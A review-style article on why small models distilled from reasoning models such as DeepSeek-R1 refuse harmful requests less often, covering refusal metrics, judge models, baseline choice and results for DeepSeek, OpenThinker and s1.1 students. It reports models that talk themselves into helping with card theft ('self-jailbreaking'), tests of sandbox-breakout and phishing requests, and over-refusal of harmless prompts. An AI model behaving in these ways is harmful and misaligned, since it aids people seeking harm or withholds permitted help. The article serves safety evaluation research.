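# Safety regressions in small models distilled from reasoning models

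## Reasoning traces, student models and refusals

Reasoning distillation teaches a small language model to work through problems in writing. A developer collects written solutions from a larger model that already does this well (the teacher) and trains the smaller model (the student) to reproduce them. The best-known students are six models that DeepSeek released in January 2025 together with their teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The method works well for mathematics and code, but many students refuse harmful requests less often than ordinary chat models do. A safety regression is a decline of this kind relative to a stated comparison model. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an early safety assessment of R1, found that a distilled model did worse than the original in every safety test. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which documents an open series of students, reports that fine-tuning on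 reasoning "inadvertently degrades" the safety training of Qwen2.5 models.

### Pretrained, chat and reasoning models

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To generate text, it picks a token, appends it and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text, and a great deal of it: about 6 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, an open model family whose training *Olmo 3* (2025) lays out stage by stage. The result is a pretrained model. It can continue a question in many ways, only some of which are answers, and nobody has yet trained it to refuse anything. (The boundary is blurrier than it sounds. Olmo 3's developers deliberately include instruction data and thinking traces in this first stage.)

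A second round of training turns the pretrained model into a chat model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method as a mix of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns to produce the answers that people or a scoring model rate higher. For harmful requests, the answer to imitate or prefer is a refusal. On 330 harmful instructions, the pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and its chat version 0%. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%.

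Much of this effect comes from the first few words of the answer. The Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. When Qi and colleagues started the answers of the pretrained model, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The probabilities that the two models assigned to each token of a harmful answer also differed most at the first few positions. So a good part of what safety training added to these models was a strong tendency to open with a refusal, which is a reason to pay attention when later training changes how a model opens.

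Developers also train for targets other than refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had "safe-completion" training. Safe-completion training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. The most important models below are older or smaller, and researchers still mainly count their refusals.

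A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training one largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and is rewarded for the attempts that reach the right answer. This training produced long chains of thought. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o, which has no separate thinking stage, wrote an average of 711 tokens in all. DeepSeek also gave R1 some safety training in a second round of reinforcement learning, using a safety reward model it had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

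### How a student learns from traces

DeepSeek's recipe has four steps, and other developers' recipes look broadly similar.

1. Collect prompts, mostly problems whose answers someone can check.
2. Sample several traces for each prompt from the teacher. A trace is a chain of thought followed by an answer. (Strictly, DeepSeek sampled its reasoning traces from a checkpoint partway through R1's training.)
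3. Keep only the traces whose final answer is correct, as judged by a fixed rule or by another model holding the reference answer. DeepSeek also threw out chains of thought that mixed languages or were hard to read.
4. Fine-tune the student on what remains. DeepSeek made two to three passes over about 800,000 examples, which averaged 5,355 tokens each.

DeepSeek trained the students only with this supervised fine-tuning. It left out a reinforcement learning stage, although it expected one to improve them further, and Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that there is no record of safety training for the students either. Developers still like the method because it gives small models strong results in mathematics. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard high-school mathematics competition,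 where GPT-4o solved 9.3%. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6%, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47.0%.

Harmful requests have no reference answer, so the correctness filter in the third step can't check responses to them and gives developers no reason to include such requests.

The fourth step minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the student predicts the training text. For a prompt $x$ and a trace $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

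$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens of the trace before position $t$. If the student gives the next token of the trace a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gives the token a probability of 0.01, the token adds about 4.6. Training nudges the weights so that the tokens in the trace become more likely, and the surprising ones contribute most.

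The loss depends only on how well the student predicts the text of the traces. Suppose that the starting model, the exact checkpoint from which fine-tuning begins, reliably refuses harmful requests, and that the traces contain mathematics but no such requests. A student that still refuses and one that no longer does will have the same loss if they predict the mathematics equally well. The refusals need not disappear, since nothing in the training pushes directly against them, but they may change as a side effect because the weights that produce mathematics also produce everything else.

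The students' loss has no term that protects older behaviour, though some training methods include one. The reinforcement learning objective for R1, for example, subtracts a penalty (a KL divergence) that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model. This protection was loose, because DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps.

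### From an immediate answer to a chain of thought

Fine-tuning on traces also changes the output format. A chat model begins its reply right after the user's message, so its first words already have to lean towards refusing or complying. A student writes a marker that opens the thinking section, a chain of thought and a closing marker before it writes the answer.

When asked for help with stealing payment-card data, a typical chat model opens with a stock refusal, and the rest of its reply follows from that. A student model's output instead opens by restating the question. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) traces a request in this category through s1.1-7B, a chat model fine-tuned on about a thousand reasoning traces. The chain of thought labelled the request as problematic, then introduced the possibility that the user was a security professional testing defences, although the user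 had offered no such excuse, and the answer went on to help. Yong and Bach use the term "self-jailbreaking" for cases like this, where a model reasons its way to compliance without any trick from the user. The chain of thought could equally have ended in a refusal, because the new format adds reasoning that can go either way at the point where the chat model would have been refusing.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a model's chain of thought affects how it responds to harmful or borderline prompts. They sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 such prompts, and then five answers for each chain. In all four models tested, answers that shared a chain agreed with each other much more than answers that shared only the prompt. In one of DeepSeek's student models, the outcome often seemed settled after one sentence of the chain, at least on prompts that the researchers had picked because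 different chains led to different outcomes.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more sceptical about the role of thinking in refusals. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model's final answer would be a refusal, using the model's internal state at the first token of the chain of thought. Its accuracy was 76–88%, with refusals and non-refusals weighted equally. Switching thinking off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts. DeepSeek's students were not among the four main models tested, so these figures may not apply to them. The two results are still compatible, because most prompts lean one way before any thinking is visible, and the opening of the chain can change the outcome on the rest. A student's chain of thought is probably better understood as a place where a refusal can fail than as careful deliberation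 about whether to refuse.

### Counting refusals

The main quantity in this literature is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Many papers call it attack success rate even when the requests are plain and involve no attack. Qi and colleagues distinguish the two, using "harmfulness rate" for plain requests. Others report the complement, such as the "safety score" in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), which is 1 minus the attack success rate, so higher is better. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. It need not add up to 100% with the harmful-compliance rate, because a model can also give a vague, evasive or useless answer.

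Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Its rate needs to be read alongside the other two because a model that refuses everything has a harmful-compliance rate of zero but is useless. Student models show this trade-off between safety and usefulness. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student refused 1.6% of harmless prompts, while two safety-tuned versions refused 36.4% and 41.2%.

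Five test sets come up repeatedly.

- StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has 313 harmful requests in six categories, all specific enough for a grader to tell a useful answer from a useless one.
- JailbreakBench, from Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, pairs 100 harmful requests in ten categories with 100 harmless ones on the same topics.
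- AdvBench is an older set of 520 requests that a language model wrote, and it is repetitive: Souly and colleagues counted 24 about the same kind of weapon.
- AIR-Bench, from Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-Bench 2024*, has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies, including milder matters such as automated loan decisions.
- XSTest, from Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, measures over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that look alarming, such as how to kill a Python process, plus 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

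Nobody reads thousands of answers by hand, so researchers use a judge model: a second language model that receives the request, the answer and grading instructions, and returns a label or a score. StrongREJECT's judge decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

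A refusal scores 0. A compliant answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63. An incoherent answer scores close to 0 even if it isn't a refusal, which matters for very small students that may try to answer a request but lack the ability.

The choice of judge can change the results a lot. The crudest method searches for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as harmful. On 300 answers that Chao and colleagues used for comparison, this method agreed with human labels 56.0% of the time, against 90.7% for Llama-3-70B with a suitable prompt. The first Llama Guard, a purpose-built safety classifier, missed 60.9% of the harmful answers. Studies also use different thresholds. Yong and Bach use a strict cut-off of 2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5. Zeng and colleagues give half a point to ambiguous answers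 and then count only full refusals.

Researchers evaluating reasoning models must also decide whether the judge sees the chain of thought. Yong and Bach show it only the final answer. DeepSeek tried both on HarmBench, a test set that also covers copyright. R1 without its external filter had a safety score of 58.0% when the judge saw only the answer and 35.0% when it also saw the chain of thought. This one setting changed the score by 23 points, which is as large as some of the regressions researchers are trying to explain, so harmful-compliance rates from different papers are rarely comparable without adjustment.

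### Why students might refuse less

There are four main candidate explanations, and more than one can be true of the same student.

- The training data may have contained no safety traces, meaning traces that reason about a harmful request and end in a refusal or a safe answer, so the student never had a refusal to imitate.
- The teacher may refuse well enough itself, but its refusals may not transfer to the student through the traces.
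- Reasoning training may have overwritten refusals that the starting model had, destroying their internal basis as a side effect of learning mathematics and code.
- That internal basis may have survived but no longer control the answer, a case of suppression, which would fit Yong and Bach's observation that students often recognise a request as harmful and help anyway.

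## Which model a student should be compared with

Distillation can overwrite or suppress a student's refusals only if the student had already learned to refuse. Some students had, but others probably had not, because developers don't always start from a chat model. When a paper calls a student "less safe than its base model", "base model" may mean a pretrained model, the starting model or the chat counterpart, and these can differ greatly in how often they refuse.

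### Where DeepSeek's students started

*DeepSeek-R1* lists the checkpoint that DeepSeek fine-tuned to make each of its six students. The table shows each checkpoint next to the chat model of the same name and size.

| Student | Starting model | Chat counterpart | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.0001 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.00008 |
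| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.00007 |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.00006 |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00005 |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | the same model | 0.00002 |

Only the 70B student began as a chat model, as "Instruct" in the name of its starting model indicates. The other five began as pretrained models, two of them specialised in mathematics. This is easy to miss because DeepSeek's table lists all six starting points under "Base Model", and its introduction compares the students with "their original instruction-tuned counterparts", which sounds as if the students were trained from those counterparts.

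The 70B student is therefore the only one of the six for which the chat model is also the starting model. It is an unusual case to generalise from, because it is the largest and DeepSeek trained it with the smallest learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights), a fifth of the rate for the 1.5B student. Developers commonly use lower rates for larger models, so the low rate probably wasn't an attempt to protect the safety training, but it could have had that effect.

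### Splitting the gap in two

Let $H$ be a model's harmful-compliance rate. The gap between a student and its chat counterpart is the sum of two differences:

$$H_{\text{student}} - H_{\text{chat}} = (H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{chat}}) + (H_{\text{student}} - H_{\text{start}})$$

The first bracket compares the starting model with the chat counterpart, and its value is fixed before the student is trained on any traces. The second bracket is the change during distillation. The numbers in the following table are invented to show how much the split matters.

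| Invented case | Chat counterpart | Starting model | Student | Gap to counterpart | Present at the start | Change in distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 40% | 35 points | 0 | +35 |
| B | 5% | 30% | 40% | 35 points | +25 | +10 |
| C | 5% | 55% | 40% | 35 points | +50 | −15 |

A researcher who tests only the student and its chat counterpart will report a 35-point regression in all three cases. In case A, distillation caused the entire regression. In case C, distillation made the model safer, but the student is still far less safe than the chat model because it never received the chat model's safety training. Only the last column can show a loss caused by distillation.

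The full 35-point gap is still useful to someone choosing whether to download the student or the chat model, whatever caused it. But it is the wrong number for deciding between the four explanations, because overwriting and suppression can only explain the loss of refusals that the starting model had.

The s1.1-7B model from the stolen-card example has the same structure as case A. Yong and Bach report that its developers fine-tuned it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so its starting model is its chat counterpart and the first bracket is zero. Any regression in s1.1-7B arose during reasoning training. Reaching the same conclusion about DeepSeek's 14B student, for example, would require measuring how pretrained Qwen2.5-14B responds to harmful requests.

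### How often pretrained models refuse

The first bracket is hard to estimate because many pretrained models already refuse some requests. The 2024 LessWrong post *Base LLMs refuse too* tested three pretrained models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They refused 48% on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. The pretrained models weren't declining everything, since both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, according to the post's summary. The post counted refusals by opening phrases such as "I cannot", so it probably missed some that were worded differently.

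One possible reason is that transcripts of ChatGPT, including its refusals, had leaked into the web text used for pretraining. This can't fully explain the refusals, because LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the requests even though Meta trained it on text from before ChatGPT's release. Its refusals were different, though. They were short and blunt, and in some the model said it didn't understand the request or couldn't help, which the post calls "incompetent refusal". A model trained to predict text may have learned that people often reply to requests by saying they can't help.

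Commenters disputed whether these were pretrained models in the ordinary sense. One pointed out that Qwen2's developers included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in its pretraining data, and that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's. This matters for DeepSeek's students because four of the six began as Qwen2.5 models. If Qwen's developers did the same for Qwen2.5, those four had already seen much assistant-like text before distillation, perhaps including refusals.

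A pretrained model also has no single refusal rate, because its behaviour depends heavily on the prompt. A follow-up test in the comments used Pythia 12B, an older model with openly documented training data. With a bare "User" and "Assistant" layout, it refused 13% of harmful requests and often produced nonsense. When the prompt also included two sentences describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused 100%, though many of the refusals were incompetent.

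Measurements of harmful compliance vary about as widely. Qi and colleagues' two pretrained models gave harmful answers 68.6% and 85.4% of the time. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reported a rate of 44% for a standard pretrained model and 11% for one whose developers had built safety into pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), an ordinary pretrained model scored 9.89% on a test called JB-Completions. These studies used different test sets and judges, so the spread from about 10% to 85% isn't all due to the models. But it is too wide for anyone to assume the starting model's rate. If a student had a 40% rate, distillation would look very damaging compared with a starting rate of 10% and beneficial compared with one of 85%.

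### What published comparisons used

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* correctly compares DeepSeek's 70B student with Llama-3.3-70B, the model that student was trained from. The student's lower safety rates are therefore evidence of a change during distillation. However, the comparison covers only one student, and it resisted a separate set of jailbreak prompts slightly better than Llama-3.3-70B did.

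Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six students and described the results as safety before and after distillation. They used the Instruct version as the "before" model in every case, but DeepSeek's own list gives a different starting model for five of the six. Most of their results therefore measure the full gap. On multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, the 8B student scored 7.3 points above Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that Chinese text in the training data made up for what Llama lacked. That may be right, but the student wasn't trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the 7.3 points don't measure what the training data added.

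Their only true before-and-after pair, the 70B student and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, gives a mixed result. Accuracy at recognising risky content fell from 87.4% to 82.6%, but on questions a model should decline, the refusal rate rose from 52.5% to 55.1% and the rate of harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 3.5%. These questions were in Chinese and many were about discrimination, so the results don't overturn the English ones, but they suggest that the sign of the second bracket can depend on the test.

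*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) compares the 7B and 8B students with "aligned regular LLMs such as LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5", but notes elsewhere that DeepSeek's students did not come from aligned models. Its central claim is that reasoning training masks a safety mechanism that the original model had. For these two students, that mechanism would have to be a tendency to refuse that the pretrained models had picked up. Given the refusal rates above, that is possible, but it is a weaker claim than that reasoning training masks a chat model's safety training.

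Yong and Bach write that the "base models" in their study all had harmful-compliance rates below 5% on StrongREJECT. The base model for s1.1-7B is a chat model, and it is the model s1.1-7B was actually trained from. The comparison models for DeepSeek's students were probably chat models too, because a rate below 5% would be surprisingly low for a pretrained model. Yong and Bach describe self-jailbreaking as a product of reasoning training on safety-aligned models, which fits s1.1-7B well but not five of DeepSeek's students.

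Chat counterparts also vary in safety. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official chat release, complied with roughly 70% of clearly harmful requests. A student compared with it could answer most harmful requests and still show no regression. DeepSeek's 7B student could be compared with either the mathematics chat model that Zhang and colleagues used or a general Qwen2.5 chat model. The mathematics models may be easy to match on safety. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 15.8% of the questions, the highest rate of any model they tested, while the 1.5B student gave them to 7.1%.

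### Whether the judge reads the reasoning

Even with the right comparison model, the measured size of a regression depends on whether the judge reads the student's chain of thought, because the extra text gives the judge more chances to find something harmful.

The unfiltered R1's 23-point drop on HarmBench is the largest example, but it is not typical. On the five other public safety tests in *DeepSeek-R1*, showing the reasoning changed the score by about one point or less, and on two of them the score rose. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result largely to copyright requests, such as for the lyrics of a well-known song. A chain of thought that tries to recall the lyrics might count as a violation even if the answer leaves them out. This could explain part of the 23-point difference, although DeepSeek doesn't break it down. The drop is therefore a poor guide to results on requests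 about violence or fraud.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* is a better guide for a student because the same judge scored the 70B student's reasoning and answers separately. On AIR-Bench, 46.0% of the student's answers and 40.4% of its chains of thought were safe. Llama-3.3-70B scored 52.9%, so the regression is 6.9 points for the student's answers and 12.5 points for its reasoning.

The less safe reasoning followed two patterns. In some outputs the model wrote harmful material, flagged the problem near the end and refused in the answer. In others it identified the risk early and worked towards a safer response, but mentioned related, fairly general information. The first pattern is a hazard when users can read the chain of thought, as they can with an open model on their own computer, and the second is a much milder one.

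Judging only the answers is a fairer way to measure whether refusals disappeared, because it treats the student and the chat model alike. Scoring the reasoning separately helps estimate how much harmful text a user could get.

### Length limits, sampling and judge errors

A student may write thousands of tokens before answering, and researchers often limit this thinking to save computation. Yong and Bach fixed the thinking at 500 tokens, whereas DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens of output in its own evaluations. A tight limit could raise the harmful-compliance rate by cutting off a late realisation that would have led to a refusal, or lower it by cutting off an excuse that would have led to compliance. The effect may often be small, since Ri and colleagues could mostly predict refusals from the first thinking token, but only testing the same student with several limits would show whether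 it is.

The decoding method, which determines how a model chooses each token, also matters. *Base LLMs refuse too* used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. DeepSeek found that greedy decoding made long-output reasoning models repeat themselves more and gave unstable results, so it sampled tokens at random with a moderate temperature and averaged over several answers. If the starting model is scored with greedy decoding and the student with sampling, a difference between their scores could come from either the decoding or the training. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, argue that evaluators should treat the model, prompt template, decoding method, stopping rule and judge as one system. Their evidence concerns accuracy on reasoning problems, but the advice also applies to refusals.

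Small test sets add noise. With 100 requests and one answer to each, a measured rate of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. With StrongREJECT's 313 requests, the margin is about 5 points. Some of the differences between students and their comparison models are no larger than this.

Judge errors are more awkward, because more data doesn't remove them. Suppose that a judge catches a share $s$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others. The measured rate is then

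$$M = sH + f(1 - H)$$

and if the judge is equally reliable on both models, the measured difference between them is

$$M_{\text{student}} - M_{\text{start}} = (s - f)(H_{\text{student}} - H_{\text{start}})$$

A judge that makes errors at the same rates on both models makes the regression look smaller than it is. The first Llama Guard missed 60.9% of harmful answers in Chao and colleagues' comparison, so a true 30-point regression measured with it would appear as 12 points at most. If the error rates differ between the two models, the results can show a regression that doesn't exist or hide a real one. This is a realistic risk because students and chat models write differently, and an answer's length or structure might affect the judge's verdict as well as its content.

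Judges can be accurate enough for some purposes. Yong and Bach checked their GPT-5 judge of self-jailbreaking against 250 hand-labelled chains of thought. Of the chains it flagged, 93.9% contained self-jailbreaking, and it flagged 93.0% of all the chains that contained it. False alarms and misses nearly cancel, so the judge's total count for that sample would be off by about 1%. The check did not cover the separate judge that scored the harmfulness of the answers.

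### Incoherent answers

Pretrained and very small models often fail to produce a usable answer. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given the chat model's prompt format, and the researchers had to change the format before they could test it. A phrase-matching judge counts such output as compliance and a judge of harmfulness counts it as safe, so how safe the starting model appears depends on the measure. Incoherence may also partly explain the 9.89% in *Beyond Safe Data*.

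This matters for the second bracket because distillation teaches a pretrained model to answer questions properly. In another invented example, a starting model refuses 30% of harmful requests, answers 20% harmfully and produces nonsense for the other 50%. After distillation it still refuses 30%, but it answers 60% harmfully and produces nonsense for only 10%. Its harmful-compliance rate has risen by 40 points. Distillation made the student more dangerous than its starting model, but not through overwriting or suppression, since the refusal rate did not change.

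A harmful-compliance rate alone can't distinguish this from a real loss of refusals. Researchers would need to report refusals, harmful answers and unusable answers separately for both the starting model and the student. The problem is probably worst for DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which began as a small pretrained mathematics model.

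## How much less the students refuse

Students that began as chat models refuse plain harmful requests about 6 to 58 percentage points less often than those chat models did. The drop is smallest for DeepSeek's 70B student and largest for OpenThinker-7B, an open student that began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both figures compare a student with its actual starting model, unlike most other published figures.

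### DeepSeek's 70B student

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* tested the 70B student, its starting model and its teacher on four sets of harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the results. On the first three sets, an answer counted as safe if it contained nothing that helped with the request. In the fourth, a phishing test, the model talked to a simulated victim over several turns, and a conversation counted as safe only if the model never tried to deceive the victim.

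| Share of safe responses | Prompts | Llama-3.3-70B | 70B student | Teacher (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks (MITRE) | 377 | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Code-interpreter abuse | 500 | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Spear phishing | 200 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student did worse on all four tests, but the evidence is stronger for two of them. The 27-point fall on code-interpreter abuse, where the user asks the model to run malicious code or break out of its sandbox, is far larger than sampling error. The AIR-Bench fall is modest, but the test is large enough to make it reliable. The 4.8-point fall on cyberattack requests is within the margin of error, which is about 6 points for two rates measured on 377 prompts, and the phishing score was already too low to fall much.

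The AIR-Bench average also obscures differences between categories. Llama-3.3-70B was more than 20 points safer than the student in some categories, including operational misuse and security risks, but the student was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity. Distillation seems to have changed which requests the model refuses as well as how many.

The student's drop in safety doesn't appear to come simply from copying its teacher, R1. On AIR-Bench, R1 scored 1.3 points below Llama-3.3-70B, the student's starting model, while the student scored 6.9 points below it, so moving towards R1's behaviour can't account for most of the loss. The student also scored below both models on code-interpreter abuse, though its 6.4-point gap to R1 there is about the size of the sampling error. On cyberattack requests, R1 was by far the least safe of the three, and the student scored much closer to Llama-3.3-70B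 than to R1.

The student's unsafe answers also scored higher overall for helpfulness than Llama-3.3-70B's. The researchers took AIR-Bench questions that both models had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two reward models, which are trained to predict how helpful people would find a text. The researchers describe reasoning models' answers as more detailed and better structured. Reward models may give higher scores for structure itself, so I would not read these scores as a precise measure of added danger.

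The phishing test gives similar evidence. On a scale from 0 to 5, the student averaged 1.96 for social-engineering skill, compared with 1.61 for Llama-3.3-70B and 2.89 for R1. The grader was Llama 3.3, so any preference for its own style would have disadvantaged the student.

Two other studies compared the same two models and also found a loss of safety. In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 350 pairs of responses that a safety classifier had flagged and asked GPT-4o which response was safer. It chose Llama-3.3-70B's response in 45.7% of cases and the student's in 32.3%. The other study also covers students that lost far more safety.

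### OpenThinker and s1.1

In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested four students on StrongREJECT, again with GPT-4o as judge. All four began as chat models, so each row below compares the same model before and after distillation.

| Student | Starting model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.21% | 37.29% |
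| OpenThinker-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.00% | 46.04% |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.00% | 49.38% |
| DeepSeek's 70B student | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 95.63% | 89.17% |

The four starting models refused almost equally often, but three of the students lost about half or more of their refusals. DeepSeek's 70B student lost only 6.5 percentage points, so it understates how much refusal distillation can remove. It differs from the other three in size, model family, training data and training settings, and we can't tell from these results which of these differences limited its loss. In the 2025 version of the study, Zhao and colleagues also tested R1, which refused 95.62% of the requests, about as many as the chat models.

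The students also got worse at following instructions. On IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions such as a required closing phrase, OpenThinker-7B fell from 67.84% to 34.20% and s1.1-32B from 77.26% to 37.34%. DeepSeek's 70B student fell less, by 13 points. The drop in refusals therefore looks more like part of broad damage to what the models learned in chat training than a change specific to harmful requests.

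The starting models refused only 11–20% of disguised requests from the WildJailbreak test, so their refusal rates could not fall much further. The rate fell to about 5% in the two 32B students but rose from 19.50% to 28.25% in the 70B student. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* found a similar improvement on other jailbreak prompts, so the 70B student's improvement is probably real.

In their study of self-jailbreaking, Yong and Bach also report that students comply with harmful requests at high rates. The exact level for any one student is much less certain than the direction of the change. Zhao and colleagues found that the 70B student refused 89% of StrongREJECT requests, while Jiang and colleagues rated only 55.3% of its responses on the same test safe. Jiang and colleagues had Llama Guard judge the chain of thought together with the answer, which probably explains much of the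 difference.

### Smaller losses in Chinese

Zhang and colleagues got much milder results from their Chinese tests of all six DeepSeek students. The averages below compare the students with their chat counterparts.

| Average over six models | Chat counterparts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions about risky content | 76.17% | 74.00% |
| Risky questions the model declined | 60.65% | 59.36% |
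| Risky questions it answered responsibly, with positive guidance | 55.58% | 50.65% |
| Risky questions it answered harmfully | 5.58% | 3.13% |

Higher is better in the first three rows and lower is better in the last, so the students were slightly worse on three measures and better on the fourth. Almost nine tenths of the average fall in harmful answers comes from the two pairs built on mathematics models, where the rate more than halved at 1.5B and fell from 7.13% to 3.02% at 7B. At 14B and 32B, the chat models gave no harmful answers, and the students gave them 1.30% and 0.86% of the time. The percentages imply a test of about 460 questions, so those rises amount to about six and four answers.

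The average losses are small, but some individual losses are large. The 14B student's rate of recognising risky content was 9.8 points lower than its chat counterpart's, and its rate of responsible answers was 13.2 points lower. On multiple-choice questions about discrimination, every student did worse, and the 7B student's accuracy fell from 61.52% to 36.09%.

The chat models declined only about 60% of the Chinese questions, so they had fewer refusals to lose than on StrongREJECT. A bad response to a question that invites a prejudiced opinion also may not give anyone dangerous help. The results do rule out a loss of the same size in every language and on every kind of question.

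### A higher threshold or poorer discrimination

A student might refuse less because its threshold for refusing is higher, even if it still tells harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before. In that case, it should refuse fewer requests of both kinds. It might also refuse less because it has become worse at telling the two apart, which can reduce refusals of harmful requests while refusals of harmless ones stay level or rise.

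Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates the two. If a model refuses a share $h$ of harmful requests and a share $f$ of harmless ones, its discrimination is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A pure change of threshold moves both terms equally and leaves $d'$ unchanged. The formula assumes that the model's sense of how harmful requests are follows two bell curves of equal width, which is only a rough approximation here.

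The usual evidence comes from XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Llama-3.3-70B fully complied with 96.8% of them and the 70B student with 94.8%, so over-refusals rose from 8 to 13. If the student's lower AIR-Bench score had come purely from a higher threshold for refusing, over-refusals should have fallen to about 5 according to the formula. The rise is only weak evidence against a pure threshold change, because the two rates come from different test sets, the difference is a few prompts, and the starting model over-refused so rarely that XSTest could hardly have detected a higher threshold.

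Some of the student's over-refusals also look more like confusion than caution. When asked about Harry Potter's criminal history, it said it had no access to internal company information.

The OpenThinker series is a better test because its harmful-compliance rate changed so much. *OpenThoughts* reports results for three generations of 7B students on HarmBench and XSTest. The last column counts every answer that wasn't harmful as a refusal.

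| Student | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | Over-refusal (XSTest) | Approximate $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 36.8% | 4.4% | 2.0 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 42.8% | 2.4% | 2.2 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 55.5% | 5.6% | 1.5 |

From the first generation to the second, harmful answers rose and over-refusal fell, which is consistent with a higher threshold for refusing. From the second to the third, both rose, and $d'$ fell by more than sampling noise would easily explain. So the threshold can rise and the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones can weaken, even within one series of models.

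*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* found more pronounced errors in both directions. Distilled students had a safety score of 20% on adversarial prompts, compared with 80% for their chat counterparts, but they declined 32.00% of ordinary questions about right and wrong, versus 0.52%. They declined only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended, where declining is sensible, against 24.52% for the chat models. A higher threshold for refusing can't explain the increase on moral questions. However, those questions required a fixed verdict ("wrong" or "not wrong"), and some of the apparent refusals may be small models failing to give one.

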